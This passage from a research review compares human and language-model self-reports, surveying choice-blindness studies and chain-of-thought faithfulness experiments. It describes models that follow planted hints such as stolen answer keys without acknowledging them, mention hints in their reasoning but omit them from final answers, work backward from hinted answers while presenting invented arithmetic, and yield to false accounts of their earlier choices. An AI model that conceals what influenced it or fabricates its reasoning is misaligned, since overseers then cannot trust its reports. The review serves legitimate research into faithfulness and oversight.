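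The gap in accuracy between people and their observers is evidence of privileged access, but it doesn't show that people had watched themselves deciding. A participant may already have known that she hates small homes. Morris and colleagues looked for signs of this, but found that people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate, and that observers did no better when they were demographically similar to the participant. Neither result rules out prior knowledge, because people can know their own tastes without much experience of renting, and a stranger of the same age and sex may not share them.

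Morris and colleagues suggest a stronger test: shift people's weights with a subtle cue whose effect is hard to predict, and see whether they report the change. Research on well-known biases comes fairly close to this. Morris, Perlmutter and colleagues (2025), in *Are people aware of biases in their judgment and decision-making?*, gave 727 people tasks that each induced one of 11 biases, such as anchoring, in which an arbitrary number pulls people's estimates towards it. Participants then said whether and how each bias had influenced them. Their reports correlated with the actual influence at between 0.3 and 0.45. The reports were therefore somewhat informative, but even a correlation of 0.45 accounts for only about a fifth of the variation. Perlmutter, Firestone and Phillips (2026), in *Introspecting visual biases*, reported that people can introspect on three classic visual biases that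 researchers had widely assumed were closed to introspection.

### How far does the result extend?

Participants' choices of homes and films were easier to explain than many everyday decisions, because a table put every attribute into words and the researchers then asked about each one by name. Nobody could forget to mention a factor. This method could not have detected an influence missing from the table, such as the company director's bias against Arya. Participants first described in their own words how they had chosen, but Morris and colleagues did not analyse those descriptions. Their study shows that people can rate the importance of listed factors, but not that they would name the right ones if simply asked why they chose as they did.

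Individual accuracy also varied widely around the averages, from near perfect to worse than chance. To explain this, the researchers measured people's reasoning ability, attention, experience and self-reported insight into themselves, but none of these reliably predicted accuracy. A person's feeling that she understands her own choices is therefore a poor guide to whether she does. Some of the variation may be noise, because each person's correlation is based on only nine attributes.

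Morris and colleagues regard their figures as lower bounds, because any flaw in the fitted models would tend to make people look less accurate than they were. That seems right for this task, but accuracy could easily be lower in ordinary life, where people rarely see their options laid out in a table.

Researchers also disagree about how many choices participants should make. In *Assessing Metacognitive Knowledge in Subjective Decisions*, Cash and Oppenheimer (2024) argue that asking for more than 100 choices tires people and pushes them towards relying on one attribute. This may be why so many of the people choosing homes relied on one attribute. Their own task has 14 choices, each among three homes with six attributes. Their statistical model can also detect preferences that a simple weighted sum would miss, such as a preference for medium-sized homes.

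*Parental rights or parental wrongs* (Cash and Oppenheimer, 2024) used a similar method to study choices between hypothetical schools and came to a more pessimistic conclusion. The average correlations between stated and fitted weights ranged from 0.34 to 0.54, close to what the decision scientists had expected for homes. But fewer choices give a rougher estimate of each person's weights, which can disagree with an accurate report. Morris and colleagues used 100 choices because simulations showed that they needed a large number to measure individuals properly. A short task may therefore make people look less accurate than they are, while a long one may encourage them to choose in ways that are easy to report.

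### Thinking aloud

Long before these experiments, Ericsson and Simon (1980) proposed in *Verbal Reports as Data* that people can accurately report what passes through their attention while they work on a task. Someone multiplying 17 by 45 in her head might say "7 times 45", then "315", then "765", because she has to keep those numbers in mind. If she adds 3 and 4, she has no steps to report because the answer comes straight from memory.

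On this account, a person who thinks aloud only has to voice what she is already attending to. If an experimenter asks her to explain herself, she has to produce something extra, which may change how she carries out the task. If the question comes later, she has to retrieve her thoughts from long-term memory and may fill gaps by inference without realising it. *How to Study Thinking in Everyday Life* (Ericsson and Simon, 1998) again contrasted thinking aloud with describing or explaining one's thinking.

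Some of the best evidence that people can report their reasons accurately comes from card sorting. In an experiment by Verplanck and Oskamp, people put about 72% of the cards in the correct pile but stated a correct rule on only 48% of the trials, so they seemed to know more than they could say. Dulany and O'Connell pointed out in 1963 that people could also be right by luck. There were two piles, so someone who knew the answer on 44% of the trials and guessed on the rest, getting half of those right, would also score 72%. That 44% is close to the 48% of trials on which people stated a correct rule. When Dulany and O'Connell repeated the experiment, people put the card in a different pile from the one they had said they would on only 11 of 34,408 trials.

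The agreement is impressive but somewhat easy to achieve, because a person who has just announced a rule can then follow it. It doesn't show that she could detect an influence she had never noticed, and Ericsson and Simon did not expect her to. They thought Nisbett and Wilson's participants had failed because the experimenters asked about things that had never been in the participants' memory, waited too long to ask, or asked questions people could answer with a theory. They admitted that they could only speculate about what those participants had been attending to.

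Thinking aloud also protects better against false reasons than against missing ones. Ericsson and Simon cite the psychologist Karl Duncker's remark that a think-aloud record is fairly reliable for what it contains but not for what it omits. A shopper who thought aloud while choosing stockings might have described every comparison correctly without mentioning the stockings' position.

Thinking aloud can affect how people perform a task. *Methodological issues in judgment and decision‐making research* used a computer to record which information people looked up while they made judgements. Thinking aloud affected how long they took, but not what they looked up or how accurate they were. But in other experiments, it changed people's accuracy at simple addition and at choosing between two gambles.

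The participants who chose homes and films did well under conditions that Ericsson and Simon distrusted. They answered general questions after making 100 choices, when they had probably forgotten most of the individual decisions. But Ericsson and Simon allowed that someone who knowingly follows the same procedure every time, such as always taking the bigger home, can report that procedure without remembering any particular occasion.

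### Guided interviews

An interviewer may be able to help people recover what they were attending to. Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (*A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, 2013) repeated the face-swap experiment with 30 management and engineering students. Each student explained six choices, and the experimenter had secretly swapped the photograph for three of them. In one of those three cases, the student was interviewed for 17 to 45 minutes while the photograph stayed face down.

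The interviewer asked the student to picture the moment of choice again and answer questions such as "When you see the pictures, what happens?" The interviewer never asked "why", on the theory that it draws out justifications. If the student drifted into general remarks about her taste, the interviewer brought her back to what she had done on that occasion.

Students detected 33% of the swaps without an interview and 80% after one. These figures include swaps that they identified only after the experimenters revealed the trick. Students noticed 10% of the swaps as soon as they saw the photograph again without an interview, and 32% after one. This improvement needs explaining, because one would expect students to forget more during a long interview.

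The interviewer knew which photographs were wrong, which may explain the result. Petitmengin and colleagues replied that the transcripts contained no hints about the faces, and that using an interviewer who didn't know would have changed the conditions of the original trick. An independent interviewer would still have made the result more convincing. The interview also gave students repeated practice at picturing the face, which would help them spot a swap whether or not they knew why they had chosen that face.

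The main difficulty with using the result as evidence about reasons is that catching the swap may not show that a student described her decision accurately. Petitmengin and colleagues argue that if students remembered the moment so well, their descriptions of how they had decided must be reliable too. But all the students who missed the swap after an interview had chosen by the feeling a face gave them, while most of those who caught it had compared features, at least in part. A student could therefore describe her feelings accurately and still miss the swap. The researchers also took detailed, consistent descriptions as a sign of authenticity, although a confabulated story can be consistent too. In a footnote, they mention a better check, which is to compare a student's statement about which photograph she looked at first with a recording of her eye movements.

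### Conditions that favour accuracy

People seem to report their reasons best when they paid attention to the steps of the decision. Memory experiments give this some support. In a 1966 study discussed by Ericsson and Simon, Dean and Martin had people learn pairs of items that they could connect through a third item from an earlier list. Most people reported using at least one such connection, but those who practised for ten extra rounds reported fewer, presumably because the answers had become automatic. The benefit of attention is still an inference for decisions such as choosing between homes, because Morris and colleagues told all their participants to pay attention to how they were choosing and so had no comparison group.

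People also seem to report their reasons more accurately when a decision depends on a few explicit factors. Most people who chose homes by a single attribute could say which one, while reports about biases were much less accurate. This is only indirect evidence, because the two sets of experiments differed in many other ways. A direct test would give people the same choices with and without a table of attributes.

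*A comparison of concurrent and retrospective verbal protocol analysis* (2000) found that people who spoke while deciding made more statements, and revealed more about the steps they went through, than people who reported afterwards. The fuller reports were not necessarily more accurate, but other researchers found substantial forgetting or fabrication in later reports on all four tasks they tried. Delay probably matters less when people have followed one policy throughout.

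People may also report their reasons more accurately when they have a clear preference. This would fit the link between confidence and detection in Grassi and colleagues' experiment, and *People confabulate with high confidence* connects confabulation with decisions that rest on weak internal evidence. People may therefore explain a choice less accurately the less they cared about it.

The remaining condition is that the true reason does not threaten a person's self-image. Few people would be ashamed to learn that they care about kitchens. Morris and colleagues suggest that in choices about other people, participants may be motivated to overlook their own social biases, or may notice them and prefer not to report them. This is plausible and fits the director who could not accept that she was biased, but none of these experiments varied how embarrassing an accurate answer would be. Researchers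 could test it by having people choose between job applicants who differ in a sensitive attribute, such as sex or age, as well as in harmless ones, and checking whether people report the influence of the sensitive attribute less accurately.

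## Do AI models misreport their reasons in the same way?

Language models' explanations also leave out things that influenced their answers. Researchers can show this more directly in models than in people by asking a model the same question with and without a hint. Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They gave models multiple-choice questions along with solved examples in which the correct option always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked that letter for a new question even when it was wrong. According to Barez and colleagues, accuracy fell by as much as 36%, and the chains of thought never mentioned the pattern. They instead gave reasons for whichever option the model picked.

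This resembles the stockings survey, except that the models' options really did differ, and sound reasoning would have led to one of them.

Yanda Chen and colleagues tried six kinds of hint on newer models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). Developers train a *reasoning model* to write a long chain of thought before it answers. When a hint changed the answer, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 about 39%. The chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that acknowledged it, so the models don't seem to have omitted it for lack of space.

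Models without this training do worse. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025), James Chua and Owain Evans found that DeepSeek-R1 mentioned hints 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model. DeepSeek-R1's score was 20 points higher than in Chen's study, so the result depends on how researchers run the test.

### Newer models and different judges

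Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested 12 open-weight reasoning models, whose parameters anyone can download. Each model answered 498 exam questions without a hint, then again with each of six hints pointing to the same wrong answer. One hint said a Stanford professor favoured that answer. Others said that the model had given it in an earlier conversation, that the grading program counted it as correct, or that someone had taken it from the answer key without permission. Another put the answer in a label attached to the question, and the last moved it to the top of the options.

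Young counted a hint as influential only if the model switched to the hinted answer, which happened 10,276 times with the five hints that added text. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, then judged whether each chain of thought acknowledged the hint, and found that 69.7% did. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained almost none of the difference.

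DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly twice what Chen and colleagues had found. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, the judge accepted looser acknowledgments, and the company running the model may have updated it. So the higher figures are not good evidence that models have become more faithful. All of Young's hints also pointed to wrong answers, and models may treat helpful hints differently. In an experiment by Cornish and Rogers that Young cites, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints on logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

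Young examined the effect of the judge in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), by having three automatic judges assess the same 10,276 cases. A search for telltale phrases such as "the professor suggested" found acknowledgments in 74.4% of them. When a panel of three AI models also reviewed the cases that the search had missed, the figure rose to 82.6%. Claude Sonnet 4 gave the figure of 69.7%. The gap between the panel and Claude was much larger for some hints than for others:

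| Hint | Cases | Phrase search and panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A professor's opinion | 2,034 | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 650 | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| A label attached to the question | 1,531 | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| The grading program's expected answer | 2,829 | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| A stolen answer key | 3,232 | 88.4% | 79.4% |

For the professor's opinion, the two judges agreed on 56.5% of cases, which is hardly better than chance. One judge accepted 97.3% of the chains of thought and the other 53.9%, so they would have agreed on about 53.7% even if their verdicts had been unrelated. A common measure of agreement, Cohen's kappa, divides the improvement over chance by the largest improvement possible:

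(0.565 − 0.537) / (1 − 0.537) ≈ 0.06

A kappa of 1 would mean perfect agreement.

The judges disagreed because their criteria differed. Suppose a model writes that a professor favours C, works through the problem at length, and concludes that the answer is C. A phrase search counts this as an acknowledgment. Claude was told to accept it only if the text presented the professor's opinion as a reason for the answer. Claude's standard is closer to faithfulness, because a faithful explanation must correctly say how a factor mattered. But Young did not compare either judge's verdicts with human ones, so it is unclear which made fewer mistakes. The choice of judge can also reverse a comparison between models. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 with the phrase search and panel, and seventh with Claude.

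### What the reasoning admits and the answer leaves out

A reasoning model produces both a chain of thought and a final answer, and many readers look only at the answer. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Young searched both texts for words related to the hint in 10,506 cases from the same experiment. The words appeared only in the chain of thought in 55.4% of cases, in both texts in 32.4%, in neither in 11.8%, and only in the answer in 0.5%. Someone who read only the answers would have seen no sign of the hint in about two thirds of cases.

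Models differed widely in how often they mentioned a hint in their chain of thought but left it out of their answer. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B used words related to the hint in 93% of its chains of thought but in none of its 819 answers. Qwen3.5-27B mentioned the hint only in its chain of thought in just 19.6% of cases. The kind of hint also mattered. When the hint involved a professor, models mentioned the professor in both the chain of thought and the answer 58.8% of the time. When it was a stolen answer key, they most often mentioned it only in the chain of thought.

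These figures are rough because Young's word lists include "source" and "evaluation", which could easily appear in reasoning unrelated to a hint, and the search would miss a hint that a model paraphrased. A final answer is also usually much shorter than a chain of thought, and Young had asked the models to select an option, not to explain what had influenced them. Still, length can't fully explain why some models repeated most of their acknowledgments in the answer and others repeated none. Young suspects that training is responsible. If developers reward only the final answer, a model may learn to use a hint in its reasoning but leave it out of the answer, where it would look suspicious.

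When a model mentions the hint in its reasoning but not in its answer, its behavior seems less like confabulation than like that of the participants who noticed that a photograph was wrong and explained it anyway, because the information was available but did not reach the person asking.

### Contradictory answers to ordinary questions

Like many experiments on people, hint tests are limited because the researcher sets out to mislead. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026) looked for unfaithful reasoning without planting a hint. They asked models pairs of questions such as "Is X larger than Y?" and "Is Y larger than X?", where one answer had to be yes and the other no.

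One pair of questions concerned the Ajay River in India and the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. When asked whether the river was south of the salt flat, Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly said no in 198 of 200 attempts. In one of these, it reasoned that India is in the northern hemisphere and Argentina in the southern. When asked whether the salt flat was south of the river, it wrongly said no in 126 of 200 attempts. This time it argued that places on different continents are not south of one another in any meaningful sense. In other pairs, models changed the facts, giving the same film different release dates depending on the question.

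Each chain of thought may look reasonable by itself, so the problem is visible only when someone compares the two. Arcuschin and colleagues did this for 4,834 pairs, with ten attempts at each question. They counted a pair as unfaithful only if the model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points, the model leaned towards yes or no across similar questions, and its errors followed that leaning. For example, if a model tended to say no about locations, a pair would count as unfaithful if the model got all ten attempts right when the correct answer was no, but only three when it was yes.

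GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate, at 13.49% of pairs. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 0.37%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was 1.84% without extended reasoning and 0.04%, or two pairs, with it. But when the researchers let Claude reason for much longer, its rate rose slightly, because it answered some questions it had previously declined for lack of information and made up reasons for its answers.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate of 0.04% in Arcuschin's study does not contradict its poor result on the hint test. The hint test includes only answers that the hint changed, and measures how often the model's explanation mentions the hint. Arcuschin's rate is a share of all question pairs, including the many that the model answered from facts in its training. The low rate may therefore mean that a leaning towards yes or no seldom decided the answer, rather than that the model's explanation would have disclosed the leaning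 when it did.

It is also uncertain whether the models settled on an answer before they argued for it. Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that rewording a question might change which facts a model recalls, in which case a chain of thought could correctly describe how the model reasoned from false facts. They think rationalisation is more likely, partly because they could detect some of the models' leaning towards an answer in their internal activity before the reasoning began. They call this evidence preliminary.

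The same researchers found another kind of unfaithful reasoning when models worked on hard mathematics problems. Models sometimes reached the correct answer through an illogical step that they presented as part of a proof. When the researchers showed them the step separately, the models classified it as illogical.

### Does leaving out a hint make reasoning unfaithful?

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava object that hint tests treat an incomplete explanation as an unfaithful one. They first reproduced the usual result with three small models, which failed to mention the hint in at least 80% of the cases where it had changed their answer. In one of several further tests on the same chains of thought, they replaced the whole chain with three dots to see whether the answer changed. It changed more than 20% of the time in many settings, and 60% of the time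 in one. The reasoning had therefore contributed to those answers even though it left out the hint.

They also traced how a hint could affect an answer through reasoning that never mentioned it. The hint changed what the model wrote, and that text then led it to the hinted answer. This is good evidence that such reasoning can influence the answer. But like the director's biased interview notes, reasoning can affect a decision without revealing what shaped it.

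Zaman and Srivastava also tested repeated attempts, because a language model usually chooses its words partly at random and can produce many different chains of thought from the same prompt. For each question, they collected attempts in which the model had used the hint, and estimated the probability that at least one of a given number of attempts would mention it. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the probability over 16 attempts was almost 90% for Google's gemma-3-4b but below 50% for the other two models. Zaman and Srivastava concluded that many omissions depend on what a model happens to include in a short account. More attempts made little difference when the hint was in a label or a visual marking, which suggests a more persistent failure.

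The 90% figure is less reassuring than it sounds. Suppose a model has only a 13% chance of mentioning the professor in any one attempt. The probability of at least one mention in 16 independent attempts is then

1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 0.89.

Users normally read one explanation, so they would still miss the hint about seven times in eight. The experiment shows that the model can mention the professor, but not that its usual explanation is faithful.

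In the November 2026 version of their paper, Barez and colleagues accept the warning that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness, but reply that any notable amount is still dangerous. That reply leaves open how much unfaithfulness would remain after correcting for the overstatement. Their requirement that a chain of thought disclose all the critical causes is a better reply, because a hint that changed the model's answer is surely a critical cause.

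In another example, the reasoning does more than omit the hint. Jack Lindsey and colleagues gave a Claude model a trigonometry problem with a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote out a calculation that reached 0.8 and then 4. The researchers traced its internal activity and found that it had started from the hinted 4 and worked backwards to an intermediate value that would lead there. The written steps presented invented arithmetic as the source of the answer, and adding more such steps would not have made the account more faithful.

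Barez and colleagues distinguish such cases from ones in which a model also uses a shortcut that it does not mention. They describe the reasoning in the latter as "lossy, not false" and say it may be useful if someone checks it. Zaman and Srivastava similarly distinguish unfaithful explanations from incomplete ones, and they state that not all chains of thought are faithful. Both groups think that hint tests are insufficient by themselves. Barez and colleagues point out that a model that always acknowledges hints might still write steps that had no effect.

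The dispute matters because many researchers already rely on chains of thought as explanations. Barez and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 recent papers on chain-of-thought reasoning and estimated that 21.7% had methods or safety arguments that would fail if the reasoning were unfaithful. Among papers on medical AI, 14 out of 35 did.

### Choice blindness in people and models

The closest comparison between people and models is Wu's choice blindness study, which gave both a similar task. AI companies often pay people to compare two answers from a model, and use their preferences in training. Wu had 50 people each compare 20 pairs of answers online. After some choices, Wu showed participants one answer on a new page, told them they had selected it, and asked why it was better. Four times per person, it was the answer they had rejected.

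The participants missed 91% of the 200 swaps, close to the 87% that people missed at the time in the original experiment with faces. Thirty-nine participants missed all four of their swaps. In one case, the question was why people call Lucifer the "morning star". The participant had chosen an answer about the planet Venus but then saw the rejected answer, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet and one of the brightest objects in the sky. The participant praised this answer as specific and accurate, and repeated the claim about Lucifer's brightness.

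Nine participants who had not objected to any swap described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards, so they had noticed more than they reported at the time. They may therefore not have been confabulating, which supports the doubts that Grassi and colleagues raised about earlier studies. Wu argues that this makes no difference to AI training, since a company that records the wrong preference gets the same bad data whether or not the participant noticed the swap. Many participants may also have had no strong preference to remember, since they agreed with the existing ratings of the same answers only 56.1% of the time, compared with about 50% expected by chance.

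Wu then gave 200 pairs to each of 15 language models. After a model chose an answer and gave its reasons, Wu calmly told it that it had preferred the other answer and asked it to elaborate. Nine models accepted this false account in at most 1.5% of cases, and the other six in 4.1% to 33%. In a pilot test, DeepSeek-V3 called one answer unhelpful and repetitive, then praised the same answer as clear and focused after Wu said the model had chosen it.

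In another version, the model's first message contained the letter of its choice but no reasons. DeepSeek-R1 accepted the false account 51.7% of the time, up from 1.5%. Three other models did significantly worse, six remained almost perfect, and one improved. Wu takes this as evidence that some models had only been matching text.

This is plausible, but DeepSeek-R1 could still have found the letter it had chosen in the conversation. It may have accepted the claim because the user made it, rather than because it couldn't check. Wu's results show that models readily give way to users. When Wu described their choices correctly but said the other answer was much better and they should reconsider, the typical model switched answers 91.4% of the time.

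The human and AI results are also not directly comparable, because the models' input included their original choice, while people could not look back at theirs. If Wu had left each participant's original choice and reasons on the screen, people would presumably have caught far more of the swaps. The 91% and 1.5% figures therefore do not show that models are better than people at recognizing their own choices.

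### Why re-reading a transcript is not introspection

Suppose one of Wu's participants had written down "I chose the answer about Venus." She could have used the note to catch the swap, but so could a stranger. She would have learned from it what she chose, without gaining privileged access to how she chose it. A model that catches a false claim by re-reading the conversation is in the same position, because a different model could catch it from the same transcript.

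*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) explains why a model's later report about a choice need not come from any stored record of that choice. The text so far determines the model's internal state, which determines how probable each possible next piece of text is. The program then selects one, often at random. If a user later asks about the choice, the question becomes part of the text, and the model enters a new state from which it predicts a reply.

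This does not rule out accurate self-reports. When a model processes its earlier text again, it repeats many of the computations behind its original answer, and some of these might inform its explanation. A different model reading the same transcript would not have that advantage. To find out whether a model uses such information, researchers have to ask about something the transcript does not reveal.

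Shkolnikov's main example is a choice that never took place. Shkolnikov gave two open-weight models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, a list of ten numbered options and told them to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". For each model, the text up to this point was the same in every run, so the model's state was also the same. It could not have chosen option 3 in one run and option 7 in another.

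When Shkolnikov later asked which option they had chosen, the models named one anyway, and their answers were spread across all ten. A model asked repeatedly in the same game could answer 3, then 7, then 1. In a comparison game, the text stated at the outset that the secret choice was number 8. The models gave that option about 99.9% of the probability, so they were able to report a choice when one existed.

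Shkolnikov also let a model name an option, added that option to the conversation and asked for an explanation. The model gave reasons for the option it had just named. When the text supplied both a choice and a reason from the start, the model reported the supplied reason. An explanation given after a choice can therefore fit the choice even if the stated reasons played no part in making it.

The experiment is about as clear as the one with P.S., the split-brain patient who explained why he had pointed to the shovel. In both cases, the researcher knows that the speaker cannot be reporting the decision. The experiment with the models shows only that they had made no choice specific to one run. They could still have had preferences, such as favouring number 7 in every run. It also does not show that models always invent their reasons, just as the experiment with P.S. did not show that people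 always do.

An explanation can also sound insightful because the model has just learned the right answer. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, asked six models to match three short exam answers to the ages and sexes of their writers. The 17-year-old had written formally, and several models usually took him for an adult. After Lee revealed the correct matches and asked what had led to the original guesses, DeepSeek V4 mentioned stereotyping in 68 of its 114 explanations. Before that, it had been the least accurate and most confident of the six. Stereotyping may well have caused its mistakes, but anyone who saw them could have given the same explanation.

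### What the human and AI failures have in common

People and models can both give fluent, specific reasons that leave out a cause the researcher planted, and these reasons often sound no different from accurate ones. Both also seem easier to mislead about their choices when their preferences are weak. Wu's models were more likely to accept a false account of a choice if their original preference was weak, and people in Grassi's experiment were less likely to object to a swap if they had been unsure. The information missing from an explanation may also turn up elsewhere, such as in a person's answers to a questionnaire after the experiment or in a model's chain of thought that the user never reads.

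People and models make similar mistakes in ordinary reasoning too. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, gave everyday problems to 142 people and 46 language models. In one problem, a bowl of soup is on the table and someone turns on the stove. Both people and models often failed to conclude that the soup would get colder, though they did well when the soup was on the stove. People in a second group tended to repeat their errors when they saw the same problem again, and some justified them. The errors shared by people and models suggest that both rely heavily on familiar patterns. They do not show that their explanations fail for the same reason, because the study mainly measured whether answers were right, not whether people and models could say what had produced them.

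### Where they differ

A person keeps some memory of how she made a decision, though it may fade or change, and a skilled interviewer may help her recover more of it. In these experiments, by contrast, a model's only lasting record of the conversation was the text. If a reason was not in the text, the model could not remember it when asked later. At best, it could work out the reason again from the same text.

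People may also misreport their reasons because they want to seem fair, avoid looking foolish or spare the experimenter embarrassment. The hint test gives only mixed support for explaining models' omissions in the same way. Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the chains of thought acknowledged a stolen answer key more often than any other hint, although a person would probably be most anxious to hide that one. The final answers acknowledged it less often than the chains of thought did. Training that rewards agreeable or respectable answers could produce this pattern even if the model has no self-image to protect.

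Anyone with access to a model's chain of thought can compare it with the final answer, which makes some omissions easy to find. There is no such record of what a shopper was thinking as she compared the stockings. The transcript also makes a model's successes harder to interpret, because the model may have read the correct answer there.

The greatest practical difference between testing models and testing people is that researchers can rerun a model from the same starting point with one sentence of the prompt removed. Nisbett and Wilson could not do this with the students who named Tide. If the model's output varies between runs, researchers can run each version a hundred times and measure how much the sentence raised the probability of the answer.

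Researchers can therefore often be more certain that a particular AI explanation left out a cause than that a particular person's explanation did. This does not mean that models leave out causes more often than people do. To compare the rates, researchers could give Young's exam questions to two groups of people, with hints for only one group, and ask everyone to think aloud. They would still have to estimate the hints' effect on people from group averages, but the human and AI explanations would at least be about the same questions.

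## Do AI models inherit unfaithfulness from human explanations?

Language models learn to explain themselves largely from text written by people, who often misreport their reasons. Models could inherit unfaithfulness from this text in two ways. They could copy human confabulations, or they could copy human explanations, accurate or not, that don't describe how the models themselves work. There is much better evidence for the second, which could happen even if people never confabulated.

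Take a manager who writes "I chose him for his experience" in a hiring report, and a language model that has learned to write the same sentence when it ranks applicants. The manager may really have chosen by experience, or she may be confabulating like Bortolotti's director. The model may really rank by experience, or it may favour male first names. This gives four cases for the model's explanation:

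| | The model ranks by experience | The model ranks by first name |
|---|---|---|
| The manager chose by experience | Faithful | Unfaithful |
| The manager was biased | Faithful | Unfaithful |

The two rows are the same because the explanation is about the model's decision, not the manager's. Whether the manager confabulated an explanation doesn't determine whether it is true of a model that copies it.

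The accuracy of the manager's report can still affect which column a model ends up in. Suppose a developer trains a model on thousands of decisions by biased managers, together with their reports. The model learns to favour men from the decisions and to write about experience from the reports. If the managers had chosen by experience, the model would have learned a method that matched the reports. Human confabulation can therefore contribute to unfaithful AI explanations, but such explanations can also arise without it.

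Removing confabulated explanations from the training text would not fully fix the problem, because it would leave in explanations that are accurate about the people who gave them but don't fit the model.

### Adding 36 and 59

The clearest example of a poor fit comes from simple arithmetic. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examines the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it adds 36 and 59. The researchers asked for a one-word answer, so the model could not write out its working.

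They found that the model used two parallel paths to add 36 and 59. One path estimated the sum by adding something near 36 to something near 60, and put the answer near 92. The other path computed the last digit, since a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 always ends in 5. The model answered 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

The researchers then asked the model how it had reached its answer. It replied that it had added the ones (6 + 9 = 15), carried the 1, and added the tens (3 + 5 + 1 = 9).

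This correctly describes the method children learn at school, which gives 95, but it misdescribes what the model did. The model did use the fact that 6 and 9 make a number ending in 5, so that part is roughly right. But it got the 9 in 95 by combining an estimate with the last digit, not by adding 3, 5 and a carried 1.

Barez and colleagues classify this as an omission, because the model did not mention its shortcuts. That seems too generous, since the model also described a carrying step in place of the estimate. A reader who believed it would expect the wrong kinds of mistakes. Forgetting to carry gives 85, for instance, while a poor estimate could be off by ten in either direction.

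The faithfulness of the model's explanation doesn't depend on whether the people who wrote about carrying really add that way. An adult who works out 36 + 59 in her head may round 59 up to 60, get 96 and subtract 1, but still describe carrying if someone asks, in which case her explanation would be unfaithful too. The model's explanation might have been accurate if the model had first written the sum out in columns and taken its answer from that working.

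Anthropic suggests that Claude learned to explain arithmetic by simulating explanations people had written, but had to learn to do arithmetic "in its head" without such guidance. This is plausible, because text on the internet contains many descriptions of carrying and presumably none of Claude's two paths. But Anthropic offers this only as a possibility and did not test it by training a model without those descriptions. The researchers also acknowledge that their method captures only a fraction of a model's computation, even on short prompts.

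### Explanations that fit people better than models

Some explanations can be recognized as false without looking inside the model, because they describe human actions the model can't perform. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to write a short poem about elephants and describe its creative process. The model listed six steps, from brainstorming to revision, and said it had jotted down words and phrases and read the poem aloud several times. Many poets read their drafts aloud, but the model had no means of doing so.

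Comșa and Shanahan concluded that the model was mimicking human self-reports from its training data. They allowed that some of the other steps it described might loosely correspond to something real. For example, the model said it had chosen a simple rhyme scheme, and the rhymes in its opening lines did influence the later ones. But they thought imitation was by far the most plausible source of the account as a whole. *Towards Evaluating AI Systems for Moral Status Using Self-Reports*, a 2023 paper by other researchers, had already warned that a model might report desires simply because its training text contains people's reports of theirs.

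Comșa and Shanahan wanted a self-report that a model could not have copied from people, so they asked about *temperature*, a setting that people don't have and that controls how randomly a model chooses words. When the temperature was low, the older Gemini 1.0 Pro correctly judged that it was low, because its recent answers had been consistent and unadventurous. When the temperature was high, the model gave a rambling and inaccurate reply to the same question.

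Comșa and Shanahan count the correct answer as a minimal form of introspection, because the temperature affected the text, which in turn affected the report. The answer shows that a model's statements about itself can depend on its actual state as well as on what people tend to say. It is not evidence of privileged access, since another reader could have drawn the same conclusion from the text.

Human explanations sometimes fit models well. Anthropic also studied how Claude completes a rhyming couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". Before starting the second line, Claude already represented "rabbit" as a possible ending. When the researchers suppressed that concept, Claude wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. A poet might say she picks the rhyme first and writes towards it, and that would be roughly true of Claude too.

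Similarly, when asked for the capital of the state Dallas is in, the model first identified Texas and then answered Austin. When the researchers replaced Texas with California inside the model, its answer changed to Sacramento. Someone who explained the answer by saying that Dallas is in Texas would be describing both her own reasoning and Claude's. Researchers therefore have to check task by task whether a borrowed explanation is faithful.

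### Datasets of human explanations

Most of the human explanations that models learn from appear in ordinary text, but researchers have also collected explanations specifically for training and testing models. In *Teach Me to Explain*, Wiegreffe and Marasović (2021) reviewed 65 datasets of such explanations. Researchers use these datasets to help models learn a task, to train models to explain their answers, and to score models' explanations by how closely they match human ones. Wiegreffe and Marasović point out that this score measures plausibility, not faithfulness.

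One of the largest is e-SNLI, which contains explanations for about 569,000 pairs of sentences. A pair is labelled "entailment" if the first sentence implies the second, "contradiction" if the first rules the second out, and "neutral" if it does neither. In one pair, the first sentence describes an adult holding a stick, and the second describes an adult walking away empty-handed. The label is "contradiction", and the human explanation is "Holds a stick implies using hands so it is not empty-handed."

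Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) built the *e-SNLI* dataset by paying 6,325 online workers, who wrote an average of 860 explanations each. The workers were given the correct label instead of choosing one themselves. They highlighted the words that seemed essential to it, then wrote an explanation using some of those words.

These explanations therefore justify labels rather than report how the workers decided anything, so they can't be confabulations. The workers were more like Swati, who took a question about her stockings as a request for a justification. A model that imitates them learns to justify a label, which is useful but different from reporting how it chose one.

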